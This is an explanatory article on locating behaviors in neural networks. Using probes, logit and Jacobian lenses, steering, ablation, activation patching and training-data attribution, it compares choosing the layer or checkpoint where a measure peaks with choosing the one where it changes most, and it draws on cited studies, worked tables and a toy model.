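# Locating a behavior in a neural network by where it peaks or by where it changes most

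## What is measured across layers, checkpoints and training data

Locating a behavior in a neural network means finding the layers, the stage of training or the training data that produce it. Researchers usually measure one quantity at many points, such as after every layer, and then pick either the point where it is highest or the point where it rose most. These points are often different, so anyone who wants to change the behavior has to decide which one to act on.

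In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers, questions such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Rana recorded the model's internal state after every layer and measured how often that state alone was enough to predict the model's eventual answer. The figure rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, then climbed to a peak of 94% in later layers. An engineer who wants to correct the model's wrong answers could therefore work at layer 15, where most of the information arrived, or much later, where it is easiest to read.

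For each wrongly answered question, Rana tried shifting the state at several depths, from the region typical of the wrong answer to the region typical of the right one. Shifts before the jump fixed at most 1% of the errors. After the jump, later shifts fixed more errors, and a shift at 90% of the model's depth fixed 97%. So the late position was more effective here, although Rana concedes that a shift so large and so close to the output could be writing the answer in directly.

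### The residual stream

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It begins as an embedding, which encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and usually an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts compute something from the current vector and add the result to it.

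What a layer or component adds is its write. After layer ℓ the stream is a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + w(1) + w(2) + … + w(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the embedding and w(i) is what layer i adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists until a later layer deletes it. They found hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) do this by writing the negative of what is already there. The state at layer 20 therefore holds the accumulated output of twenty layers, and an edit to that state affects all of it.

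### Getting one number per layer

Researchers need to reduce each layer's vector, which has thousands of entries, to a single number before they can plot a curve across layers.

The oldest method in common use is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from the internal vectors of a finished model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers looking for the best layer often train a probe at every layer, and often at every token position too. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's problems. A flexible probe may memorize its training examples, so some researchers train the same probe on randomized labels and subtract that score. The more basic problem is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so high accuracy shows that the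 information is present in the vector but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, by applying GPT-2's output matrix to the residual stream after intermediate layers, as if the model had stopped there. The early predictions were often nonsense or vaguely plausible words, and later ones moved closer to the final prediction, though not always gradually. In one passage that repeated the word "plasma", the correct prediction appeared only in the last few layers. The measurement at each layer is the score or rank of a chosen token.

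The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes things in the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which drops this assumption. The researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer shifts the final stream, average this over a thousand prompts, and use the average to translate that layer's vector into the final layer's coordinates before reading it. The calculation also captures the layer's downstream gain, which is how much a small change there alters the final output. Neither a probe nor the ordinary logit lens measures this.

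A third option is to collect two sets of texts that differ in one concept, average the vectors in each set at a given layer, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a difference-of-means direction. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, turns it into a number called separation:

S(ℓ) = (distance between the two averages) / (typical scatter of texts around their own average)

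Dividing by the spread corrects for the fact that the raw distance can be larger at one layer than at another simply because the vectors there are more spread out. Engineers like this method partly because they can also add the direction to the residual stream or remove it.

### Level and increment

Write m(ℓ) for whatever the chosen method measures at layer ℓ. That value is the level. The increment is the difference from the layer before, m(ℓ) − m(ℓ−1). The peak is the layer with the highest level, and the largest change is the layer with the biggest increment. It follows directly that

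m(ℓ) = m(0) + (the sum of all increments up to layer ℓ)

In Rana's Llama example, the level rises from 32 points at layer 14 to 71 at layer 15, an increment of 39. It rises another 23 points in later layers before it peaks. Henry plots both curves for every concept, with separation as the level and "velocity" as the increment, smoothed over three layers because raw differences are noisy. Across 35 models and seven concepts, the separation curve often had more than one hump, so "peak" here always means the highest one.

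The starting value m(0) is easy to forget, but it helps in interpreting the level at a late layer. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports when emotion words become readable through a model's output vocabulary. In models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they were readable from layer 0. In the 27-billion-parameter models, they stayed unreadable for half the network and then became readable in one step, at layer 23. A late layer may show a fairly high level in models of any of these sizes, but in the smaller models that level could already have been present at layer 0.

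An increment is a change in a number, so it also differs from a write, which is a vector. The two correspond exactly only if the measurement is the same dot product u·h(ℓ) at every layer, because the increment is then u·w(ℓ). Most measurements don't meet this condition. Researchers refit their probes at each layer, and accuracy cannot exceed 100% however much more the later layers write. A layer can also raise accuracy without writing anything about the concept, by removing unrelated material that interfered with the probe. And because the increment is a net change, two components that write strongly in opposite directions can together contribute almost nothing to it.

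### Checkpoints and training data

The same definitions apply to training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a researcher can run the same test on each. The final weights are the initial weights plus every update, much as the residual stream is the embedding plus every write to it.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, at 37 early checkpoints saved every thousand steps from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes classified sentences as morally loaded or neutral ("She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman"). Mean accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed through step 36,000. The large early rise is easy to date on such a curve, but small random differences could put the peak almost anywhere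 on the plateau. When the moral meaning depended on a combination of mild words, as in lying to protect someone against lying to humiliate him, the probes first detected it at around step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for single loaded words.

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, for instance by approximating how the model would differ if it had been trained without that example. Researchers can make this estimate for the finished model or for one stretch of training, and the two estimates may rank the examples differently.

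### The interventions

These measurements are meant to help an engineer decide where to act. The possible actions change different things, so what counts as success depends on the action.

Steering adds a vector to the stream while the model runs. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered models toward emotions such as joy, using the update

h ← h + α‖h‖v

where v is a difference-of-means direction of length one and α sets the strength. With α at 0.12 the added vector is 12% as long as the state it joins, which keeps the push comparable between layers. A separate classifier then scored the generated text. Success means that the target emotion becomes more probable than in unsteered text, by more than a random vector of the same size achieves, and without the text falling apart.

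To ablate a write, the experimenter replaces one component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average, since zero is not a special value for the network. The test succeeds if the behavior weakens, but a weak effect is ambiguous because models sometimes contain backup components that compensate when the main one is removed. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

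Ablating a state removes more than ablating a write. The experimenter subtracts the stream's whole component along a direction v, giving h − (h·v)v, which removes what every earlier layer contributed along v. The behavior should then disappear while unrelated abilities survive. The two ablations differ in the same way as level and increment, since a layer can hold a state that is essential to the behavior while adding nothing important itself.

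Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple version. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference. Researchers often measure this shift by the difference between the two answers' logits. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior needs it. For example, if an output requires both A and B, corrupting A alone is enough to break the output, but restoring A alone doesn't recover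 it.

Patching can mislead comparisons between layers. A component patched late in the network has already received clean input from the layers before it, so a patch at layer 20 may succeed because of what layer 12 computed. The experimenter can patch the entire residual stream, which is a state, or only one component's output, which is a write to that stream, but even a single component's output may depend on what earlier layers computed.

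Weight editing makes the change permanent by altering the parameters of one or more layers. An edit that replaces a fact succeeds if the model gives the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and its answers about neighboring facts don't change.

The last kind of intervention changes the training data by adding or removing examples at a chosen point in training. The fair comparison is with a model that received the same amount of other text at the same point. Reblitz-Richardson ran a small experiment that fine-tuned a model on moral stories, bare moral statements, or text with no moral theme. The best probe accuracy afterwards was nearly the same for all three (74%, 75% and 75%). But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the probes failed easily at 10 of 16 layers after training on the bare statements, compared with 6 or 7 after training on the other two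 kinds of text. Neither probe accuracy nor robustness to noise measures what the model does, which is what a developer who changes the data normally cares about.

### Three views on where to act

The first approach is to choose the peak, which Henry describes as the dominant practice. Researchers find the layer where a probe or a difference of means best separates the concept, and take the direction from that layer. The signal is clearest there, and everything the earlier layers contributed is available.

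Advocates of using the largest change reply that a high value at one layer or checkpoint may be mostly carried over from earlier ones. If one layer or one stretch of training raised the quantity, it is the natural candidate for the cause, and the peak may only be where the effects accumulate.

The third view is to trust neither curve until someone has tried the intervention, because both show only what an observer can read and leave out downstream gain. Early results give this view some support. Late shifts worked best for Rana, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, sound and images. Their probes read emotion best at the last of its 28 layers, where steering did no better than a random vector. The best layer for steering was seven layers earlier. Results for the largest change have also been disappointing. Henry predicted that the best place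 to intervene would be the middle of the region where a concept forms, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the evidence does not support this.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time is generally not enough to tell whether a component's effect would stay the same if something upstream changed. They propose changing both the component and what is upstream of it, then measuring the effect. In one well-studied pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head while holding the later head's output fixed altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, and it covers a single connection in a small model.

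## When the peak and the largest change disagree

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained one probe per layer of Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with 26 layers, to classify phrases as positive or negative overall. Some phrases negated their adjective, so "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. The label depends on both the adjective and whether it is negated, so the model has to combine them. Leung trained each probe on 192 prompts and tested it on 64 others. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has run.

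| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Increment | – | +0.09 | +0.05 | −0.08 | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Accuracy first peaks at layer 8 and stays at 1.00 from there on, but the largest change is at layer 4. Probes that Leung trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, so the rise in accuracy reflects something in the model's states and not just the flexibility of the probe.

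Neither layer is an obvious place to intervene. Layer 8 raised accuracy by only one prompt out of 64, because earlier layers had already produced nearly all of the gain. At layer 4, the probe still gets 17 of the 64 prompts wrong. The peak and the largest change fall at the same layer only when the biggest step reaches the maximum, as on a curve that jumps once and then stays flat or falls. They fall at different layers when accuracy rises gradually, as in Gemma. They can also differ when accuracy dips and then recovers sharply, in which case the largest change may come after the peak.

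Leung also probed for sentiment without negation, and accuracy was 1.00 at layer 0. None of the test adjectives appeared in the training prompts, but words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "wonderful" can also classify "glorious". Accuracy fell to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers. The peak is therefore at the embedding and gives no information about computation in the layers. The increments are more useful here because they at least show that no layer produced the result.

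These increases still measure only what a probe can read. Leung states that even the negation curve doesn't identify the attention heads or MLPs that combine the two words, and that finding them would take activation patching.

### Rescaling the measurement

Suppose a model's probability for the right answer after five successive layers is 0.001, 0.05, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. A researcher could plot these probabilities or convert them to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which spread out values near 0 and 1.

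| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Increment | – | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds | −6.91 | −2.94 | −0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Increment | – | 3.96 | 2.10 | 2.23 | 0.81 |

The largest change in probability is from layer 3 to layer 4, but the largest change in log-odds is from layer 1 to layer 2, where the odds rise from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 19. The layer credited with the behavior therefore depends on the scale, even though the model and data are the same. The peak is layer 5 on both scales, because a rescaling that always increases keeps values in the same order but can change the gaps between them.

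That protection applies only when the rescaling is the same at every layer. It doesn't cover Henry's separation score, which divides the raw distance between averages by a different scatter at each layer. It can also fail when a researcher averages over many prompts. The average of the log-odds isn't the log-odds of the average probability, so the two averaged curves can peak at different layers.

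Log-odds are a reasonable scale for identifying which layer wrote the answer. If the model is choosing between two tokens, the log-odds are the difference between their logits. Apart from a final normalization step, logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so the layers' contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. A developer who cares about how often users see the right answer might still prefer probability. Much of the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly during training comes from the same choice of scale.

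### Noise and spacing

An increment is the difference between two measurements, so it includes the errors of both. If those errors are independent and have equal variance, the increment has twice the variance of a single measurement and a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

The errors are often not independent, which helps. The general rule is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the last term is the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores vary together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends using this term whenever two models answer the same questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the resulting drop in variance as "free", since models tend to agree on which questions are easy. The arithmetic is the same for two layers of one model. Doubling is therefore a pessimistic figure for a researcher who tests every layer on the same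 prompts.

Even so, a small change in Gemma's results could move its largest step. On 64 prompts, the number of correct answers rises by 11 at layer 4 and by 9 at layer 5. Both steps depend on the result at layer 4, so a lucky result there makes the first look too big and the second too small. One fewer correct answer at layer 4 would have made them equal. If the dip at layer 3 was bad luck, part of the rise at layer 4 is only a return to the curve's earlier level.

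Smoothing over three layers, as Henry does, moves the largest change in Leung's figures to layer 5, where the increment is 0.14, compared with 0.08 at layer 4. It seems safer to say that most of the rise happened across layers 4 to 6 than to name a single layer.

Checkpoints add another source of noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that benchmark scores move up and down between checkpoints of a single training run, much more on the science test ARC-Challenge than on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. Reusing the same questions doesn't remove this variation, because the weights have changed. The paper measures it as the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints, relative to their average, which gives a rough minimum size for a change worth explaining.

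The spacing of checkpoints also affects where the largest change appears. Suppose a developer saves checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, and a score rises by one point per thousand steps. The score rises by 1, 2 and 4 points between checkpoints, so the last interval appears to contain the largest change even though the rate never changed.

Real checkpoints can be just as unevenly spaced. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) examined OLMo 3 7B at steps 0, 471,000 and 1.41 million. They counted the layers that preferentially amplify residual stream entries linking different clusters of activity. Of the model's 32 layers, 0 did so at the first checkpoint, 14 at the second and 24 at the third. The second interval is about twice as long as the first, so the gains of 14 and 10 layers amount to about 3.0 and 1.1 layers per 100,000 steps.

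Dividing each change by the number of steps in its interval makes the average rates comparable, but it can't show a short burst of change within a long interval. It also doesn't help if training should be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the interval from step 0 is infinitely long.

### Writes that cancel

A net increment can also be small because large writes oppose each other. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which one attention head in the first layer writes to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in a later layer together erase 90.7% of what it wrote. When the experimenters stopped those six heads from reading the first head's output, most of the erasure disappeared. A researcher who compared the stream only before the first write and after the erasure would see very little change.

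Much larger models do something similar. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares the writes of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent writes had an average similarity of about −0.2, a partial reversal. Chance is a poor explanation, because even −0.1 would be a six-standard-deviation event for random vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

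The MLPs did most of the reversing. They tended to oppose both the previous layer's MLP and the attention part of their own layer, so some of the cancellation happens within a single layer and can't be seen in the change from one layer to the next.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, instead compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, after the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the network opposed the existing stream, while those in the second half reinforced it. The early additions were also larger relative to the stream. The layers that change the stream most, relative to its size, may therefore not be the ones where a given score rises fastest.

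### A five-layer model with one number

The disagreement is easier to see in a toy model where one number, x, stands for how strongly the behavior is present. Each layer multiplies the previous value by a fixed factor a and adds its own write u:

x(ℓ) = a·x(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ)

There are five layers, x starts at zero, and the output is x(5). If a is 1, each layer passes on what it received unchanged, as in a plain residual stream. If a is below 1, each layer erodes what came before, and if a is above 1, each layer amplifies it. Substituting each equation into the next gives

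x(5) = a⁴u(1) + a³u(2) + a²u(3) + a·u(4) + u(5)

Any change at layer ℓ passes through the remaining 5 − ℓ layers, and each multiplies it by a. The downstream gain at layer ℓ is therefore a^(5−ℓ). The effects of three interventions follow directly:

- Steering, which adds d to the state after layer ℓ, changes the output by a^(5−ℓ)·d.
- Ablating the write of layer ℓ changes the output by a^(5−ℓ)·u(ℓ) in size.
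- Ablating the state after layer ℓ, by setting it to zero, changes the output by a^(5−ℓ)·x(ℓ) in size.

The effect of steering with a push of fixed size depends only on the gain. The effect of ablating a write depends on the write times the gain, and that of ablating a state depends on the level times the gain. No single curve of levels or increments can therefore rank the layers for all three interventions.

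Suppose the writes are 1, 4, 2, 1 and −3. The table gives the results for two values of a, rounded to two decimals.

| Layer | Write | State if a = 1 | State if a = 0.5 | Gain if a = 0.5 | Write × gain | State × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 3.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
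| 5 | −3 | 5 | −1.44 | 1 | −3 | −1.44 |

With a = 1, the peak is at layer 4. Increments equal writes, so the largest write and the largest change are both at layer 2. Removing layer 2's write lowers the output from 5 to 1, more than removing any other write. Zeroing the state has the largest effect at layer 4, the peak, where it lowers the output from 5 to −3. Steering works equally well at every layer, so neither curve helps choose where to steer.

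An engineer trying to eliminate the behavior would want an output of zero, and the intervention with the biggest effect may not produce it. Zeroing the state at layer 4 gives −3, because layer 5 still subtracts 3. Zeroing it at layer 2 happens to give zero, because the remaining writes are 2, 1 and −3.

With a = 0.5, the writes of layers 2, 3 and 4 each contribute 0.5 to the output. Layer 2's write is four times as large as layer 4's, but it passes through two more layers than layer 4's does, and each one halves it. Write size therefore no longer ranks these layers by their contribution. Increments also differ from writes. Layer 3 writes +2, but the level falls from 4.5 to 4.25 because the layer also discards half of what it received.

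The peak and the largest change now agree on layer 2, but this is little evidence that the behavior is located there, because interventions have their largest effects at other layers. Zeroing the state has the largest effect at layer 4. Steering and ablating a write both have their largest effects at layer 5, although ablating that write raises the output because the write was negative. If a were 1.5, steering would instead have its largest effect at layer 1, where the gain is about 5.

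The result for steering assumes a push of the same size at every layer. Wang, Dang and colleagues scaled their push to the length of the state, as many engineers do, so layers with longer states got bigger pushes. The effect then depends on the gain multiplied by that length, so a fair comparison between layers requires stating which rule was used.

### What the toy leaves out

Using one factor a for every change is the crudest simplification. In a real transformer, a small change is a vector, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes how the next layer transforms it. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the remaining layers gives the counterpart of a^(5−ℓ). Fernando and Guitchounts calculated these products for Llama 3.1 8B and found that only about seven of the 4,096 directions of change in the stream at the first layer had a substantial effect on the final state. Two changes of equal size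 at the same layer can therefore have very different effects. In an OLMo model, the comparable figure fell from about 326 before training to about 42 by the end, so training creates much of this narrowing.

Patrawala and colleagues measured something close to a for individual directions. In pairs of layers with the reversal pattern, they took the fifty directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly and calculated how the next layer responded. Together, these directions held a little over 15% of the variance in the first layer's write. The responses clustered near −1 and +0.5. A response of −1 means the next layer writes the exact opposite, so nothing remains (a = 0). A response of +0.5 means it adds half as much again (a = 1.5). So the next layer can cancel one part of a layer's write and amplify another.

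This also explains how steering can fail at the last layer, as it did for Wang, Dang and colleagues. In the toy model, the gain at that layer is always 1, so steering there must work. In a real model, a direction that separates two sets of texts may have little effect on the output.

The direction that represents a concept can also rotate with depth, whereas the toy's x is the same quantity at every layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the direction at the start and end of the region where a concept forms, for 17 concepts in 29 models, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Estimation error can't explain this, since it alone would have left the average at about 0.97. When the direction turns this much, an increment in separation reflects both how much further apart the texts have moved and which way they now differ. A vector from one layer may also work poorly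 for steering at another.

It's less clear that rotation should change which layer people pick. Henry found that a direction taken after the rotation beat one taken at the peak in 341 of 493 cases, but the gain seems to come from using a deeper layer, whether or not the direction had just settled there. Compared with control layers at a similar depth, the settled layers did better in only 263 of 493 cases, about what chance would give.

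Later layers can also respond nonlinearly, including when they compensate for damage. The toy model can still represent some compensation. If a later layer always writes −0.5 for each unit of x it receives, then a is 0.5, and removing some x also reduces the layer's opposing output.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most apparent self-repair is of this kind. The researchers gave four models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually changed the signal in those neurons from its normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to the value it would take for the opposite statement. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of those 68 had already been working against the signal before the change. Straight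 lines fitted to the responses at three settings predicted the responses at intermediate settings well. The researchers had selected the components because they write words related to truth or falsity, so 52 of 81 isn't an estimate of the rate across a whole model.

If they're right, a weak result from ablating a write doesn't mean that the write was small or that the model reacted to the damage, since the opposition was already part of the gain. But the toy model breaks down at larger doses. The responses leveled off beyond the opposite-statement value, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the straight-line rule only for the natural range. Patrawala and colleagues likewise found that a layer's ability to cancel the previous write started to weaken once they more than doubled that write. A gain estimated from small changes may therefore mislead an engineer who zeroes a whole state or steers with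 a very large vector.

What a layer writes also depends on the layers before it. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the writes of later layers changed a lot. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later writes much less, although those layers were just as important for the prediction. Early layers seem to act largely through later layers, so the effect of removing one depends on how the later layers respond.

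### Training steps have the same form

Training also adds one contribution at a time. At each step, stochastic gradient descent computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on the current examples rises fastest. It then moves the weights a small distance, set by the learning rate, in the opposite direction.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out what happens if one example is missing from one step. Immediately afterwards, the weights differ from the original run by the learning rate times that example's gradient, divided by the number of examples in the batch. Call this difference δ. At the next step the two runs have slightly different weights, so they compute slightly different gradients. For small δ the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the error. With learning rate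 η, the difference becomes

δ(next) ≈ δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)·δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind. The missing gradient, scaled by the learning rate, plays the part of the write u, and the product of the later factors plays the part of a^(5−ℓ). For a single weight with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, a is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, and each later step halves the example's effect. With zero curvature the effect persists, and with negative curvature it grows.

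The last step in getting from weights to behavior is to multiply by the gradient of whatever the researcher measures in the finished model. Removing an example is therefore like ablating a write. Adding an example is like steering, except that the size of the push depends on what the model has already learned. Resetting the weights to their initial values partway through training would be like zeroing the state.

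*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula and gives an example. A text about quantum computing seen early in training loses influence if many similar texts follow, because the model would have learned much the same thing from them anyway. If it is one of only a few such texts, its influence lasts. The score could rise equally at that step in both cases, but deleting the text would have a much larger effect when there are few others like it.

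Researchers estimated the average influence of each training batch on the final error of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. To test this pattern, they chose better training batches only at certain times. Selecting them only during the first 4% of training or less gave about half the improvement of selecting them throughout.

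Like the Jacobian products, the formula is an approximation for small changes. Hara and colleagues could bound its error tightly only when the loss surface has a single valley, which isn't true of neural networks. For networks, their bound grows rapidly with the number of training steps, so it provides little assurance that the formula is accurate when a large block of data is removed early in a long run.

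## The case for choosing the peak

Engineers usually steer with a difference-of-means vector. The main reason to take this vector from the peak is that its estimate is most accurate where the two groups of texts are furthest apart relative to their scatter.

Suppose each group contains N independent texts. Chance differences between the texts add a random error to the estimated vector. If the scatter extends over many dimensions, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true direction, and the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about

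1/√(1 + 2/(N·S²))

where S is Henry's separation score. With 50 texts per group, a layer where S is 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.71, and a layer where S is 0.5 gives 0.93. With 1,000 texts per group, even the weaker layer reaches 0.98, so the argument matters most when examples are scarce. Many engineers also use matched pairs of texts that share a topic and wording. The shared variation cancels in the subtraction, which can make the real error smaller than the formula suggests.

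The peak is also easier to identify than the largest change, because rescaling and noise affect it less. Noise can still move the peak along a plateau, but the layers there have almost the same level, so picking the wrong one makes the vector only slightly less accurate.

However, an accurate vector is useless if the later layers don't respond to it. The case for the peak therefore also depends on the measurement being high where steering has a large effect.

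### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes one based on the logit lens. The Linear Accessibility Profile applies to prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and consists of three numbers for each layer:

- Linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first. The main test model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, has about 256,000 tokens to choose from, so chance accuracy is close to zero.
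- The probe gap is how much that share rises when a small trained network adjusts the layer's vector before the output layer is applied. A large gap means that the answer is present in a form the output layer can't use directly.
- Perturbation sensitivity is how far the logits move, per unit of push, when Billa nudges the state in ten random directions. Each nudge is 1% as long as the state.

A layer's linear and adjusted accuracies lead to three predictions about steering. If both are low, the layer doesn't yet hold the answer and no steering method will work there. If only the adjusted accuracy is high, a difference-of-means vector will fail, though a nonlinear method might succeed. If linear accuracy is high, difference-of-means steering should work. In Gemma's arithmetic results, linear accuracy is zero at layer 18, although adjusted accuracy is already 0.88. Linear accuracy peaks at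 0.69 by layer 23, where the gap between the two has shrunk to 0.20.

Billa treats high perturbation sensitivity as a warning that steering will be unpredictable, and steering was weaker at the more sensitive layers. This is compatible with the expectation that high downstream gain ought to help steering, because a random perturbation doesn't point toward the answer, so its effect is little guide to the gain for a useful vector. Sensitivity in the arithmetic task also fell steadily from layer 18 to layer 24, while steering generally improved with depth, so the effects of sensitivity and depth are hard to separate.

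### Choosing a concept and choosing a layer

Billa first compared five tasks that differed in number of possible answers, group size and prompt format, and found almost no relation between a task's linear accuracy and how well it could be steered (a correlation of 0.18, not statistically significant). Billa then built a more uniform set of 25 concept families, such as Europe against Asia and metal against wood. Each family has two one-token answers, about 22 items per answer and the same style of prompt. Twenty-four of the families yielded steering results.

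For each family, Billa computed a difference-of-means vector at every layer, added it to prompts that had the other answer, and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. Peak linear accuracy predicted the largest steering effect in five models, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would mean the families had the same order on both measures. On Gemma, Europe against Asia had a peak accuracy of 0.41 and a maximum effect of about 20 percentage points, while ancient against modern had zero for both.

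Families such as ancient versus modern inflate the correlation between accuracy and steering effect, because a concept the model can't express has neither. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-8B, with 10 to 14 families in each.

The strong correlations concern which concepts an engineer can steer, not which layer to choose, because both quantities are maxima over all layers and could occur at different layers. To test the choice of layer, Billa compared linear accuracy with the steering effect layer by layer on the five original tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the task and model.

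Both quantities rise with depth, though, so part of this agreement would appear even if accuracy had no special connection to steering. Across all five tasks on Gemma, the correlation was 0.78 before adjusting for depth and 0.51 after, although only the unadjusted figure uses ranks. For geography alone, the adjusted figure was 0.37 and no longer significant. The adjustment may also be too weak, because it removes a straight-line trend, whereas linear accuracy was zero through layer 15 in every task and then climbed steeply. If steering also starts working only in the late layers, much of the 0.51 could come from that shared late start.

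Billa's comparison of selection rules is more informative. The table shows how much steering Gemma at the layer each rule selects raises the target's probability. The peak rule excludes the final layer.

| Task | Best layer found by search | Peak linear accuracy | First layer at 90% of peak | Second-to-last layer | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.284 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
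| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.081 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the peak matched the full search almost exactly. Choosing the earlier point at 90% of the peak lost nearly half the effect on analogies and about a fifth on sequences. In arithmetic, linear accuracy rose most at layer 22, but steering worked best at layer 23, where accuracy peaked. These are some of the best results for the peak in this literature.

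Always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well, however, and requires no measurement. It lost 8% of the best effect on arithmetic, 21% on geography and almost nothing elsewhere, so most of the benefit on this model came from steering late. Leaving out the final layer also matters, because linear accuracy for geography is highest there, but steering at that layer achieved 0.1% of the best possible effect.

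### What the output layer can read

The last column of the table comes from an ordinary trained probe. Its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering had almost no effect even at the layer where the probe was most accurate.

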